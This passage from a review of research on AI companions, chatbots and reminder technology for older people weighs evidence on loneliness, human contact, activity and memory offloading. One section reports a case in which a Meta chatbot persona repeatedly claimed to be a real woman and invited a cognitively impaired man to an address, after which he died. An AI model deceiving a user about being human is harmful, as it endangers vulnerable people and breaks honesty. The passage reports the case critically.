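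Even if the figures were sound, the direction of cause would be unclear. One older interviewee told Gerlich that they preferred to read several sources and avoided relying on AI so that they would not lose the ability to analyse things and decide independently. For someone like this, careful thinking came before low AI use. Fear of dependence could therefore help produce the correlation between low AI use and high critical thinking, which in turn seems to justify the fear.

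Two papers offer better measures. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) develops and validates a scale of how critically people treat what an AI system tells them. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines questions about everyday AI habits with a test of unaided reasoning, which few earlier studies had done. Researchers would learn far more about older users than they can from Gerlich's survey if they used both kinds of measure with people over 70 and repeated them after a few years.

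Most older people have had little exposure to these systems so far. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared 56 younger and 74 older adults and found no significant difference in how much they trusted AI. But 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group. Most of the older participants were judging something they had never tried, so their answers don't show how readily they would accept its advice after a year of daily use.

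Few older Americans who use chatbots think that chatbots hurt their creativity, the only effect for which Pew Research Center published figures by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 10% said that using chatbots helped their creativity and 2% said that it hurt. Among adults under 30, the figures were 25% and 20%. Older users may suffer less harm, perhaps because so few of them use a chatbot every day. They may also be slower to notice harm, and creativity is not what most of them were worried about losing.

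### Companions supplied by public services

New York State has supplied older residents with ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot that starts conversations unprompted, and local governments in South Korea have given out Hyodol, a talking doll that also reminds people about medication. These schemes could produce records on far more people, over far longer, than any home pilot. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, found only 32 primary studies that met their criteria, and the work on generative AI was newer and less mature than the work on voice systems and companion robots.

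However, conversation logs in service records measure use, not dependence. When an agent starts conversations itself, the logs may not even measure enthusiasm, because some exchanges will be polite replies, as in the Seattle pilot.

Satisfaction figures depend on whether they include people who stopped using the companion. Suppose an agency gives companions to 100 people, 60 still use them a year later, and 54 of those 60 say they feel less lonely. The agency could truthfully report that 90% of users felt less lonely. If the 40 who stopped felt no better, the figure for everyone who received a companion is 54%. Some of the 54 might have improved anyway, as their grief eased, for instance, and only a comparison with similar people on a waiting list would show how many. A company that wants to sell more devices and an agency that has to defend its budget both have reasons to prefer the 90%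 figure.

An agency could use the same records to test dependence fairly well, without the planned break that a home pilot would need. When a company's servers fail, every user loses the companion at once, whether or not they are attached to it. The agency could compare missed medication, calls to helplines and calls to relatives during the failure with those in the weeks before.

### A death in New Jersey

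A single case can show a harm that does not appear in averages. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired older man from New Jersey who had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and invited him to its apartment, giving an address. He set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train.

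His daughter had pleaded with him to stay at home, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*. He collapsed in a car park near a railway station, with severe injuries to his head and neck, and died in hospital three days later. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances. A spokesperson said the persona was not the celebrity Kendall Jenner, with whom Meta had created an earlier version, and did not purport to be her.

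The evidence that the chatbot caused the journey is strong for a single case, because the messages contain the invitation and the address. The chatbot's link to the death is less direct. He could have collapsed on any other outing, but without the chatbot he probably would not have been rushing for a train that night. The case shows that a language-model agent can lead an older person with impaired judgement into serious danger.

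It does not show how often this happens, which would require knowing how many people with cognitive impairment talk to such personas and how many of them come to harm. An appreciable number probably use some form of generative AI. In the British survey, 13 of 92 people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia did, about the same proportion as among the other older participants, though people in the survey used it mostly to find information.

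The harm in this case came more from deception than from dependence. Wongbandue was in danger because he believed the chatbot, whether or not he depended on it. Some of the German and Japanese interviewees had feared that an agent might fool them. The Guangzhou survey found the largest apparent benefit among people with few human ties. Wongbandue had close relatives who tried to stop him from leaving, but this did not protect him.

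The press tends to report sudden and dramatic harm. A man who gradually stops ringing his sister because he talks to a chatbot every evening is unlikely to appear in the news, so even a complete collection of press reports would miss much of what people in the focus groups feared.

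## Trials that measured loneliness, human contact and physical activity

Trials can answer some questions that surveys leave unanswered, because researchers decide who gets an agent and measure people before and after. An and colleagues found 36 studies that reported how conversational agents affected older people's health. They classed 26 results as positive, 8 as neutral and 2 as negative. In the positive studies, people walked more, ate better, kept up social connections, or felt less anxious, depressed or lonely.

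Neither negative result was about dependence. In one, people with dementia felt that an agent kept reminding them of getting old. In the other, an older person's conversations with an Amazon Echo disturbed the rest of the family and caused friction at home.

The count of 26 to 2 offers limited reassurance because it gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of 200. Only five of the studies observed people for more than two months, so the count is also weak evidence about dependence.

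### Why a short trial can miss dependence

Many of the retirement community's Echo owners were excited at first and then lost interest. A four-week trial may therefore measure an agent's benefits at their peak and miss most of the harm from dependence, which would take longer to appear. After three weeks with a smart speaker, for example, a woman may not yet have lost the habit of remembering her tablets, and her friends may not yet have noticed that she rings less.

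But people who lose interest in an agent also stop relying on it, so in a longer trial the benefits and the risk of dependence might fade together. The users most at risk would be the minority who keep using the agent, and a group average could hide them. Zhang and Qin note that short follow-up limits what the research can show about dependency and whether early improvements last.

### Exercise coaches and step counts

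One of the five longer studies, published by Bickmore and colleagues in 2013, tested an animated exercise coach. It included 263 sedentary older adults, according to *Coaching Through Technology*, a review of such programmes. Another review, *Effects of Mobile Health App Interventions on Sedentary Time*, reports that one group received a pedometer and a tablet with the coach, and the researchers asked them to talk to it once a day. The coach looked at their step counts, discussed what was stopping them from walking and negotiated new goals. The other group tracked their own steps with a pedometer.

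The coached group walked significantly more than the pedometer group at first, but An and colleagues report that the difference was no longer significant by 12 months. They suggest that the novelty had worn off. This is disappointing, but it is not evidence of harm. If people had come to need the coach to exercise, they might have walked less than the pedometer group once they lost interest in the coach, and An and colleagues report no such reversal.

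*The Impact of Digital Coaching Intervention for Improving Healthy Ageing Dimensions* (2023) describes a ten-week trial of the virtual coach that focus groups had feared would take over their decisions. The researchers recruited 91 older workers and retirees in Italy and the Netherlands and analysed results from 62. The share of participants who reported being highly active rose from 51% at the start to 56% after ten weeks, while the share reporting low activity stayed at 8%.

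These figures are only weak evidence that the coach made people more active, though they show no sign that it made them less active. The trial had no comparison group, and only 49 people were still answering questionnaires at the end. The number of highly active people fell from 31 to 27. Their share rose because the total number of respondents fell faster, which could happen without anyone becoming more active. The share of participants with low scores for physical health also rose, from 20% to 31%, though this may also reflect who stayed in the trial.

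Some users came to rely on the coach. A 65-year-old man walked for an hour a day and said the app made him keep to it. Another retired man, aged 70, said there were "some things I honestly do when the app reminds me". Nobody tested whether they would stop without the app. Others found it as bossy as the focus groups had predicted. One woman complained that she could not remove a daily activity the app had added to her plan, and a Dutch participant wanted "an inspiration tool, not an administration tool".

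A small Japanese pilot suggests that the source of the encouragement may matter. In *A pilot feasibility study of a tablet-based virtual community application*, Nakamura, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 residents of care facilities, with an average age of about 66. Ten wore a smartwatch that reminded them to take their medication and to walk. The other ten had the same reminders plus a tablet showing a virtual space where each member of the group had an avatar that did not talk. Residents who had walked a lot appeared as running figures, those who had hardly moved appeared on a bench, and residents could anonymously "like" one another's avatars.

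| | Steps a day, reminders only | Steps a day, reminders and community | Doses taken (of 3), reminders only | Doses taken (of 3), reminders and community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5,665 | 5,587 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Week 1 | 6,576 | 9,760 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Week 2 | 6,092 | 9,555 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Week 3 | 5,563 | 9,527 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Week 4 | 5,083 | 8,852 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

By the fourth week, residents who received only reminders were walking 10% less than before the reminders began, and missing slightly more doses. Neither change was statistically significant, and with ten people, a couple of colds could explain them. If a larger trial found the same thing, it would point to the danger that a person stops keeping track of her tablets because the watch does it, and then stops noticing its reminders.

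The community group's results are striking, perhaps implausibly so. Residents spent an average of about five minutes a day in the app, yet in the first week they walked over 4,000 more steps a day than before. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The pilot is also only indirect evidence about conversational agents, because the encouragement came from other residents.

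### Did any agent make people less active?

None of these studies shows that an agent made older people less active. *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents*, a 2021 review that was not limited to older people, is consistent with this. It covers ten randomised trials. In six, people with an agent did better on some measure of activity than people without one, and one found no significant difference. The other three gave every group an agent, so they could only compare versions of the agent.

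But the designers of all these agents were trying to get people to move. The Swiss interviewee who would have sent a robot for the glass of water was worried about a machine that saves effort. Evidence that an exercise coach increases walking doesn't show that such a machine is harmless.

Dino, Leinbach and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, reviewed 20 studies, most commonly with between 11 and 20 participants. The studies of physical activity tested whether a speaker could feasibly deliver an exercise programme. They did not test whether owning one for convenience makes people sit more. A trial of that question would give people a smart speaker connected to their lights, heating and front door and count their steps for a year, which research on smart speakers has not yet done.

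A trial of this kind would need to record where people walk as well as how much. A man who no longer gets up to turn off the lamp might lose 50 steps a day, which would be hard to notice in his total if he also walks to the shops. For someone who rarely leaves her flat, short walks indoors may be most of her exercise, and standing up may matter more than the steps.

### Less lonely, but seeing fewer people

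Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less company, or worse company, than they want. It can therefore fall either because people get more of the company they want or because they come to want less.

Suppose a woman sees friends eight times a month and would like to see them twelve times. After six months with a companion agent, she sees them six times a month and no longer wants more. Her score on a loneliness questionnaire would improve, even though she sees her friends a quarter less often.

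An older woman who stops seeing friends and talks to an agent instead may be happy with the change. But friends do things that an agent can't, such as noticing that she has lost weight or driving her home from hospital. If the agent breaks down or its maker withdraws it, those friends may also no longer be available. Trials of companion agents should therefore measure contact with people separately from loneliness, which most have not done.

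*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to November 2024, looking for effects on both loneliness and social isolation. It found 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment. Twelve measured loneliness, but none used a validated measure of social isolation. The studies could therefore hardly have detected whether agents displaced human contact, however good the results for loneliness were.

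### A trial that counted contact

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports the most informative trial of companionship for older people. The trial randomised 73 lonely people aged 65 and over, all living alone in or near Tokyo. About half received a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. The average age of those who finished was 82, and 94% were women.

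Human operators working in shifts wrote most of the robot's side of the conversation, as with the digital pet in Seattle. When participants told the robot about their day, an operator wrote a sympathetic reply for it to speak. The robot also gave scheduled greetings, quizzes and reminders, and relatives could send messages through it from their phones. Participants had about five or six exchanges with it a day.

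On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the robot group's average score fell by 3.7 points and the waiting group's by 0.6. The difference was 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9), so the robot probably helped, but perhaps only slightly. When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase had considered 7 points a meaningful difference. Participants knew whether they had a robot, which may have affected their answers.

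Before and after the four weeks, the researchers asked how often participants met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives. The robot group went from 36.6 contacts a month to 36.8, and the waiting group from 37.3 to 37.4. On average, then, people felt less lonely without seeing or ringing others any less. This is the best direct evidence against displacement among older people, although it lends no support to the idea that agents stimulate contact either. (The article's list of limitations says that the researchers did not collect data on frequency of contact, but its results include them.)

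The trial was too small to rule out a harmful change. The confidence interval for contact runs from 7.6 fewer contacts a month to 7.8 more, and losing 7.6 would mean losing about a fifth of all contact. A rough calculation from the trial's published figures shows how large a better trial would need to be. Contact changed by very different amounts from person to person, with standard deviations of 17.5 in the robot group and 14.0 in the waiting group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of four contacts a month, researchers would need about

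7.84 × (17.5² + 14.0²) ÷ 4² ≈ 246

people in each group, or seven times as many as finished this trial. The 7.84 comes from the usual statistical standards, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

A count of contacts can also miss changes in their quality. One 89-year-old woman enjoyed talking with her daughter and grandchildren through the robot. Another showed it to her friends, and it gave them something to talk about. Both are signs of stimulation, though messages through a robot could also replace visits.

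In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) later examined which participants had benefited most. They included the waiting group, which had by then also used the robot. Loneliness fell more among people who had less contact with others beforehand, the same pattern the Guangzhou survey had found among chatbot users. But the researchers no longer had a comparison group without the robot, so they could not attribute the pattern to the robot.

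One of Murayama and Takase's results is also hard to reconcile with the original trial. After adjustment for other characteristics, the group that had the robot first appears to have improved by about 3 points less than the group that waited, but the unadjusted averages imply that it improved by about 2 points more. They say the smaller improvement is difficult to explain. Until someone explains it, the finding about prior contact is best treated as a hypothesis.

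### Companions at home and in hospital

Zhang and Qin describe a two-month study by Lee (2026) of 60 older people living alone, 30 with a care robot and 30 without. Loneliness, depression and social isolation all fell more in the robot group. In interviews, participants said the robot gave them a sense of company, restored their routines and made them more confident about managing by themselves.

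The result for isolation would be evidence against the robot replacing human contact if the questionnaire measured how often people saw others. If it measured whether they felt cut off, the result is much closer to one about loneliness. Either way, the people interviewed described feeling more able to manage, which is the opposite of learned dependency. But they still had the robot, so the interviews cannot show how they would manage without it.

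Another experiment in Zhang and Qin's review followed 110 older people living alone who used a chatbot meant to help prevent dementia. Over eight weeks, those who felt more strongly that the chatbot was "present" became more resilient in their dealings with other people, but this sense of presence had no significant effect on their isolation.

In 2022, Kramer and colleagues published a randomised trial of animated agents intended to improve eating and reduce loneliness among older people living at home. An and colleagues list it among the studies that found no significant effect on diet or emotional well-being. The trial was not about how often people had company, although meals are one of the main occasions on which people see each other. A widower who learns to cook from an animated agent might eat better but stop going to the lunch club, or he might invite a neighbour round.

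The Seattle pet's successor had a larger effect on loneliness in hospital. In *A Protocol-Driven, Bedside Digital Conversational Agent to Support Nurse Teams*, Bott, Wexler and colleagues (2019) studied 95 patients over 65 in New York. On two wards, 41 patients had a bedside tablet with a cartoon dog or cat avatar that staff of the same company operated remotely. The 54 patients on a third ward had none. Students visited patients on all three wards every day. On a scale from 3 to 9, average loneliness fell from 4.98 to 3.76 with the avatar and from 4.72 to 4.35 without it.

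Whether patients had an avatar depended on their ward, so differences in nursing between wards could account for part of the gap. One of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the avatar. The study provides almost no evidence about dependence, because patients stayed for about four days and Bott and colleagues did not measure how much time patients spent with visitors or nurses. The avatar may have brought patients more human attention, because its operators asked them whether they needed the toilet and rang the nurses' station on their behalf.

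The coach trial in Italy and the Netherlands measured social ties with a standard questionnaire on relatives and friends. At the start, 22% of participants scored low enough to suggest isolation, and after ten weeks 24.5% did, which is effectively no change. The article gives very small p-values for this comparison, which would normally indicate a real change, but they evidently test something else. It also gives a p-value of 0.001 for poor mental health, even though the share of participants affected was 14.3% both times.

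The coach's suggestions led a 69-year-old man to ring his aunt and ask her to write out her recipes, and a Dutch participant liked its idea of sending a card to family or friends. Such suggestions are unsurprising, since the coach was designed to promote an active retirement. A company that earns more when people talk to its companion for longer has less reason to design it to encourage contact with family.

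### What happens when the trials are pooled

Satake and colleagues combined the ten studies that had usable loneliness scores. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate improvement. There were too few good comparison groups, so they measured only how loneliness changed from before to after among people who had an agent.

In the hospital study, loneliness fell by 1.22 points among patients with the avatar and by 0.37 points among patients without it. Measuring only the avatar group before and after would have made the whole 1.22-point drop look like the avatar's effect. People often join a study of loneliness when they feel particularly bad, and some would have felt better a month later anyway.

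*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included eight trials, all randomised, with 611 participants in total and lasting 2 to 12 weeks. Depression improved slightly more with the technology than without it. For loneliness, which only three trials measured, the review found no significant effect. The uncertainty ranged from a very large benefit to a large harm, so this result does not show that agents fail to relieve loneliness. The trials also tested a mix of technologies, including companion robots and a computerised memory-training program as well as a voice assistant.

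Together, the two reviews leave the benefit less certain than An and colleagues' count of 26 positive results suggests. This also affects the argument about dependence, because people who recommend a companion despite the risk of displacement usually do so to reduce loneliness, and that effect is well supported only for a few weeks at a time.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from language-model agents, and Satake and colleagues found only one study of such an agent. Newer studies have begun to test them, mostly with small groups. In one study that Zhang and Qin describe, researchers made a companion robot running GPT-4o respond faster. Older people found its conversation more natural, but their ratings of its companionship hardly changed. If that holds more generally, fluent conversation alone may not make people much more attached to an agent.

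### A larger trial with younger people

Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They asked about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, outcomes that the trials with older people mostly didn't measure.

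People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and spent less time with others. This held for every type of voice and conversation. The pattern matches what older people in the focus groups feared, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the loneliness may have come first, as it may have in the Guangzhou survey. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial could not show whether having one at all reduces time with other people.

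The randomized comparisons gave more complicated results. People assigned to talk about personal matters became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended conversations, but tended to become less dependent. Voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text did, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Designers therefore cannot count on reducing dependence by banning intimate conversation or adding a friendly voice.

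The participants were about 40 on average, which limits how far the trial's findings apply to older people. Most people of 40 have colleagues, children or errands that oblige them to see others, however much they talk to a chatbot. A widow of 82 may see nobody on a day when she doesn't make the effort. She has less human contact for a chatbot to displace, but each visit or phone call it replaced would be a larger share of the total.

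## Experiments on memory, judgement and outside help

Researchers running trials of companions and exercise coaches had little reason to test people after taking the help away. Psychologists routinely do this in the laboratory, often with students and in sessions of an hour or less.

People may do worse once help is removed because they never memorised a particular piece of information, or because they missed some practice while the machine did the work. Their worse performance doesn't necessarily mean they have lost an ability, and few experiments last long enough to show deskilling.

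### Copying pictures

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) tested whether people remember less of what they offload. They ran three experiments with 172 students each. The oldest participant was 66.

In the first experiment, a tablet showed 12 pictures of everyday objects, and participants recreated the arrangement by dragging the pictures into an empty grid. They could see only the original or their copy at any one time, so they could either memorise many pictures in one look or keep looking back. Looking back is offloading, because the person relies on the tablet to store the arrangement instead of memorising it.

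While copying each arrangement, half the participants could look back at the original immediately. The others had to wait two seconds each time, so they looked less often, 2.3 times per arrangement compared with 3.6. After copying 20 arrangements, everyone took an unexpected memory test.

The people who could look back freely copied each arrangement in 49 seconds, compared with 55 for the others (not counting the enforced waits), and made equally few mistakes. But in the memory test they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the others.

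They had lost information, but their abilities had probably not declined. Before the memory test, the two groups took two short tests of how much they could hold in mind without help and scored about the same.

In the third experiment, some participants had to copy one picture at a time, so they looked back at least 12 times per arrangement. Those who did not know about the memory test later placed only 1.8 pictures correctly. Those who knew it was coming placed 4.2, not far below the 4.7 and 5.2 of people who had chosen how often to look. They also spent longer copying, about 45 seconds per arrangement compared with 35.

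People can rely heavily on devices to remember things for them and still learn, if they intend to and spend the time. A man who asks his smart speaker for his sister's phone number every week may never learn it, but he probably could if he decided to. However, people rarely know in advance when they will have to remember something without help, and he finds out that he needed to know the number only when the speaker stops working.

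### How older people use reminders

Taking tablets on time depends on prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment. In 2021 Scarampi and Gilbert compared how people aged 18 to 30 and 65 to 84 used reminders for this kind of memory. Ball, Peper and Robison (2024), in *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory*, describe the task. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a screen in order, but had to remember to drag one or three of them to a different edge, such as number 3 to the top. In some rounds they could set a reminder by moving those circles towards the correct edge at the start, much as someone might leave a letter by the front door.

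*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review that Gilbert co-wrote, reports that, without reminders, the older group did worse than the younger one, particularly when there were three circles to remember. When both groups could set reminders, the older group set them only slightly more often and still did worse. The older group had also overestimated how well they would do unaided, whereas the younger group had judged themselves accurately.

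In *Optimal Cognitive Offloading* (2023), Tsai and colleagues gave 88 younger and older participants the full reward for each task they remembered by themselves and a smaller one for each task they did with a reminder. Suppose the rewards are 10 points and 6 points, and reminders always work. Someone who remembers 70% of tasks unaided would average 7 points per task without reminders and should do without them, while someone who remembers only 50% would average 5 points and should use them.

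Older participants set more reminders than younger ones, but they also needed more. Younger participants used more reminders than was best given their own memory, while the older group showed no clear bias towards using too many or too few.

Neither experiment suggests that older people are especially prone to over-relying on reminders. In Scarampi and Gilbert's experiment, older participants would have done better if they had relied on reminders more. The review also mentions an experiment in which people forgot about 45% of tasks when using their own memory and about 5% with reminders. It warns that older people who refuse reminders because they believe in "use it or lose it" give up a very effective tool, which directly challenges Gwen's view of memory as a muscle.

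People also tend to stick with their habit of using help or doing without it. According to the review, people who have decided to do without reminders are likely to keep doing so, which could harm someone whose memory is declining. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) reports that people offload more if they have previously had the chance to. A man who starts using a speaker for reminders at 70 may therefore keep using it when he doesn't need to, and one who refuses it at that age may still refuse it at 80, when he does need it.

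Ball and colleagues found that reminders could close the memory gap between older and younger people. Participants counted the syllables in words and pressed a key when a word belonged to one of up to four categories, such as fruit. When they had to remember four categories without reminders, older people (average age 67) missed more of these words than students did. When the categories were displayed at the top of the screen, the older people did as well as the students, probably because they looked at the display more often. In an earlier experiment by Henry and colleagues, however, a to-do list helped both age groups equally, so the gap stayed the same.

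Nobody in Ball's experiment had to set a reminder, because the display was always there. Using a smart speaker involves both kinds of task. Someone has to set the alarm, the step where older people in Scarampi and Gilbert's experiment fell short, but it then sounds without further effort from the user.

If reminders fail, counting the forgotten tasks could understate the harm. In an experiment by Dupont and colleagues, described in the review, people were much more likely to set reminders for tasks that earned more money. They then remembered more of the less valuable tasks on their own. People who divide tasks this way and then lose their reminders are left remembering mostly what matters least, so a man might remember to water his tomatoes but forget to take his blood thinner.

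These experiments took place on screens rather than in everyday life. Older people do worse than younger people on laboratory tests of prospective memory but tend to do as well or better in daily life. This may be because they use more reminders at home, but according to the review, researchers have little direct evidence for this.

### Memory aids in daily life

The closest test of a digital assistant for daily tasks used smartphones. In *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2021), Scullin and colleagues randomised 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia to use either a reminder app or a voice recorder app for four weeks. Their average age was 75, with a range of 55 to 92 according to Baylor University's *Older Adults Can Improve Prospective Memory Functioning Using Smartphone Technology*.

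Participants reported large improvements in remembering to do things. They completed 52% of the tasks the researchers set them, such as ringing the laboratory on particular days. But both groups had a memory aid, so the trial cannot show how many they would have completed without one. People who used their app more did better and, according to their care partners, became more independent. This held after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial cognitive ability, though more motivated people may both use an app more and try harder at other things.

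The reminder app group did better on the set tasks in the first week, but the recorder group did better by the fourth. The recorder group may have got more practice at remembering, because they had to remember to play back their recordings, whereas the app prompted its users. Or people may have stopped noticing the reminders, as may have happened with the smartwatches in the small Japanese pilot. Nobody tested the participants without their phones, which might have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

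TechANS Lab's *Smartphone-Based Solutions for Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* describes a planned trial with 200 people that continues this line of research. The trial will compare a reminder app with a paper system and follow people for six months. It should show which aid works better for longer, but since everyone will have an aid, it won't show whether using one weakens unaided memory.

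A much larger trial comes closer to answering that question. In *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"*, Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026) report on 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden, with an average age of about 75. Half received a tablet app with photographs, thinking games, and reminders about medication and appointments. The other half received only their usual care. Everyone took a standard test of thinking, marked out of 30, every six months during the 18-month trial.

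| | App | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking test at the start (out of 30) | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Thinking test at 18 months | 25.4 | 25.3 |
| Daily living skills at the start (out of 8) | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Daily living skills at 18 months | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Took both main drugs as prescribed, at 18 months | 47% | 39% |

Thinking scores at 18 months favoured the app by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.61), so a large harm to general thinking is unlikely. Both groups also lost daily living skills at nearly the same rate. Salthouse's work would lead us to expect these results, which should reassure anyone who fears that electronic reminders will hasten dementia.

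These results are less reassuring about specific habits. Many participants hardly used the app. The median was 125 launches in the first year, or about one every three days. The difference in medication-taking was not statistically significant. If participants never came to rely on the app to remind them to take their tablets, they had little opportunity to get out of practice. As in the Seattle pilot, a general test could also miss the loss of a pill routine. The games might also have offset some harm. About 40% of participants in each group dropped out.

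Unlike the app, the Amazon Alexa device that Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program Delivered via Digital Voice Assistants* was a conversational agent. The study had only 30 participants, all Australians aged 60 to 85 who reported a diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Fifteen of them chose two or three goals with a psychologist and then received prompts and activities through the device for 12 weeks. The other 15 received their usual care and weekly fact sheets by email.

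Nine of the 15 people with the device said they had met or exceeded their goals. The other group had set no goals, so choosing goals with a psychologist may have helped as much as Alexa did. People with the device also reported using more memory strategies, by 5 points on a questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 10.1). Neither their ratings of their own memory nor their care partners' ratings of their thinking improved significantly compared with the other group's.

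The increase in strategies is ambiguous because, as Yiannis and colleagues acknowledge, it could reflect the device's own alarms, lists and calendar. Someone who now asks Alexa to remember an appointment is using a new strategy, but is also doing what critics of cognitive offloading worry about. The trial did not include a memory test without the device, which would have helped to settle which description fits better.

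### Thinking after help from a chatbot

A language-model agent can do a whole task, whereas a reminder handles only a small part of one. The best-known experiment on how this affects people is Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an essay-writing study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had 54 participants, whom PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing* describes as aged 18 to 39 and from Boston-area universities.

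Kosmyna and colleagues had one group of 18 write essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and a third without any tool. Everyone wrote in three sessions while sensors on the scalp recorded electrical activity in the brain. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The researchers reported that the former ChatGPT users had not fully recovered, and described the downside of using it as "cognitive debt".

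The difficulty with quoting is unsurprising, because people who let ChatGPT write a sentence have less reason to remember it. Grinschgl's participants similarly remembered less about pictures they had copied a few at a time. Only the fourth session tested what people could do after losing the tool, so the claim about lasting effects depends heavily on that session.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found serious problems with that session. Participants had seen the essay topics before, and no comparison group kept its original tool. According to the study's results section, people who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided quoted more accurately than those who switched the other way, but the discussion section reports the opposite. Stanković and colleagues also estimated that a design like this needs about 159 participants, though they used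 a stricter standard of statistical power than most studies do.

They also dispute the interpretation of the brain recordings. Weaker connections could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. The search engine group also quoted from their essays as accurately as the group without tools, which does not fit a simple rule that people remember less when they have more outside help.

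Stronger evidence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform, without targeting older people, and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems. Half of the participants had GPT-5 beside the problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

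People who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and anyone with AI could meet that requirement by copying answers. The researchers lost 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

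The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy problems before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, had results in the same direction as the first.

What people had used the AI for seemed to matter:

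| Second experiment, final three problems | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, used it for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, did not use it | 89% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so the results do not establish that hints are safe and answers harmful. The people who ignored the AI did much better than the people who never had it, although both groups had worked alone, so using AI cannot explain the difference. Those who ignored it may have been more motivated or better at fractions, even though the groups' scores on the easy problems had not differed significantly. Some of the poor results among people who asked for answers may have a similar cause.

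Liu and colleagues see the skipped problems as a loss of persistence. If they are right, the effect resembles the learned dependency that Baltes described. But participants knew their pay did not depend on their answers, and someone who had just lost a convenient helper may have felt annoyed or seen little point in doing fractions by hand. The three problems also came immediately afterwards, so they can't show how the same people would do a month later.

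Liu and colleagues also describe two experiments on learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version that guided them towards the answer reduced the harm. Barcaui (2025) found a lasting disadvantage among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. Together with Liu's experiments, these studies make it fairly clear that people learn less when AI gives them the answers.

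### Asking about health or money

A retired bookkeeper who asks a chatbot to check her household budget already has the skill she needs, unlike a student who uses one for algebra and misses the practice he needs to learn it. The older expert pianists kept their skills by practising, so hers might fade if she stopped doing the budget herself, but this would probably take years. Experiments that last 15 minutes or a school term are too short to measure how fast it would happen.

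She also has more reason to persist than Liu's participants, who lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem, because a mistake about her pension could cost her thousands. The students who knew about Grinschgl's memory test remembered much more despite heavy offloading, so having money at stake may protect her to some extent.

Unaided ability is the wrong baseline for many questions about health. Hardly anyone can work out alone, for example, whether two drugs interact. Before chatbots, an older person would have asked a pharmacist or read the leaflet, and she might now lose the habit of doing so. An experiment could measure this by giving people a chatbot for several months, then taking it away and observing how they try to answer a new medical question.

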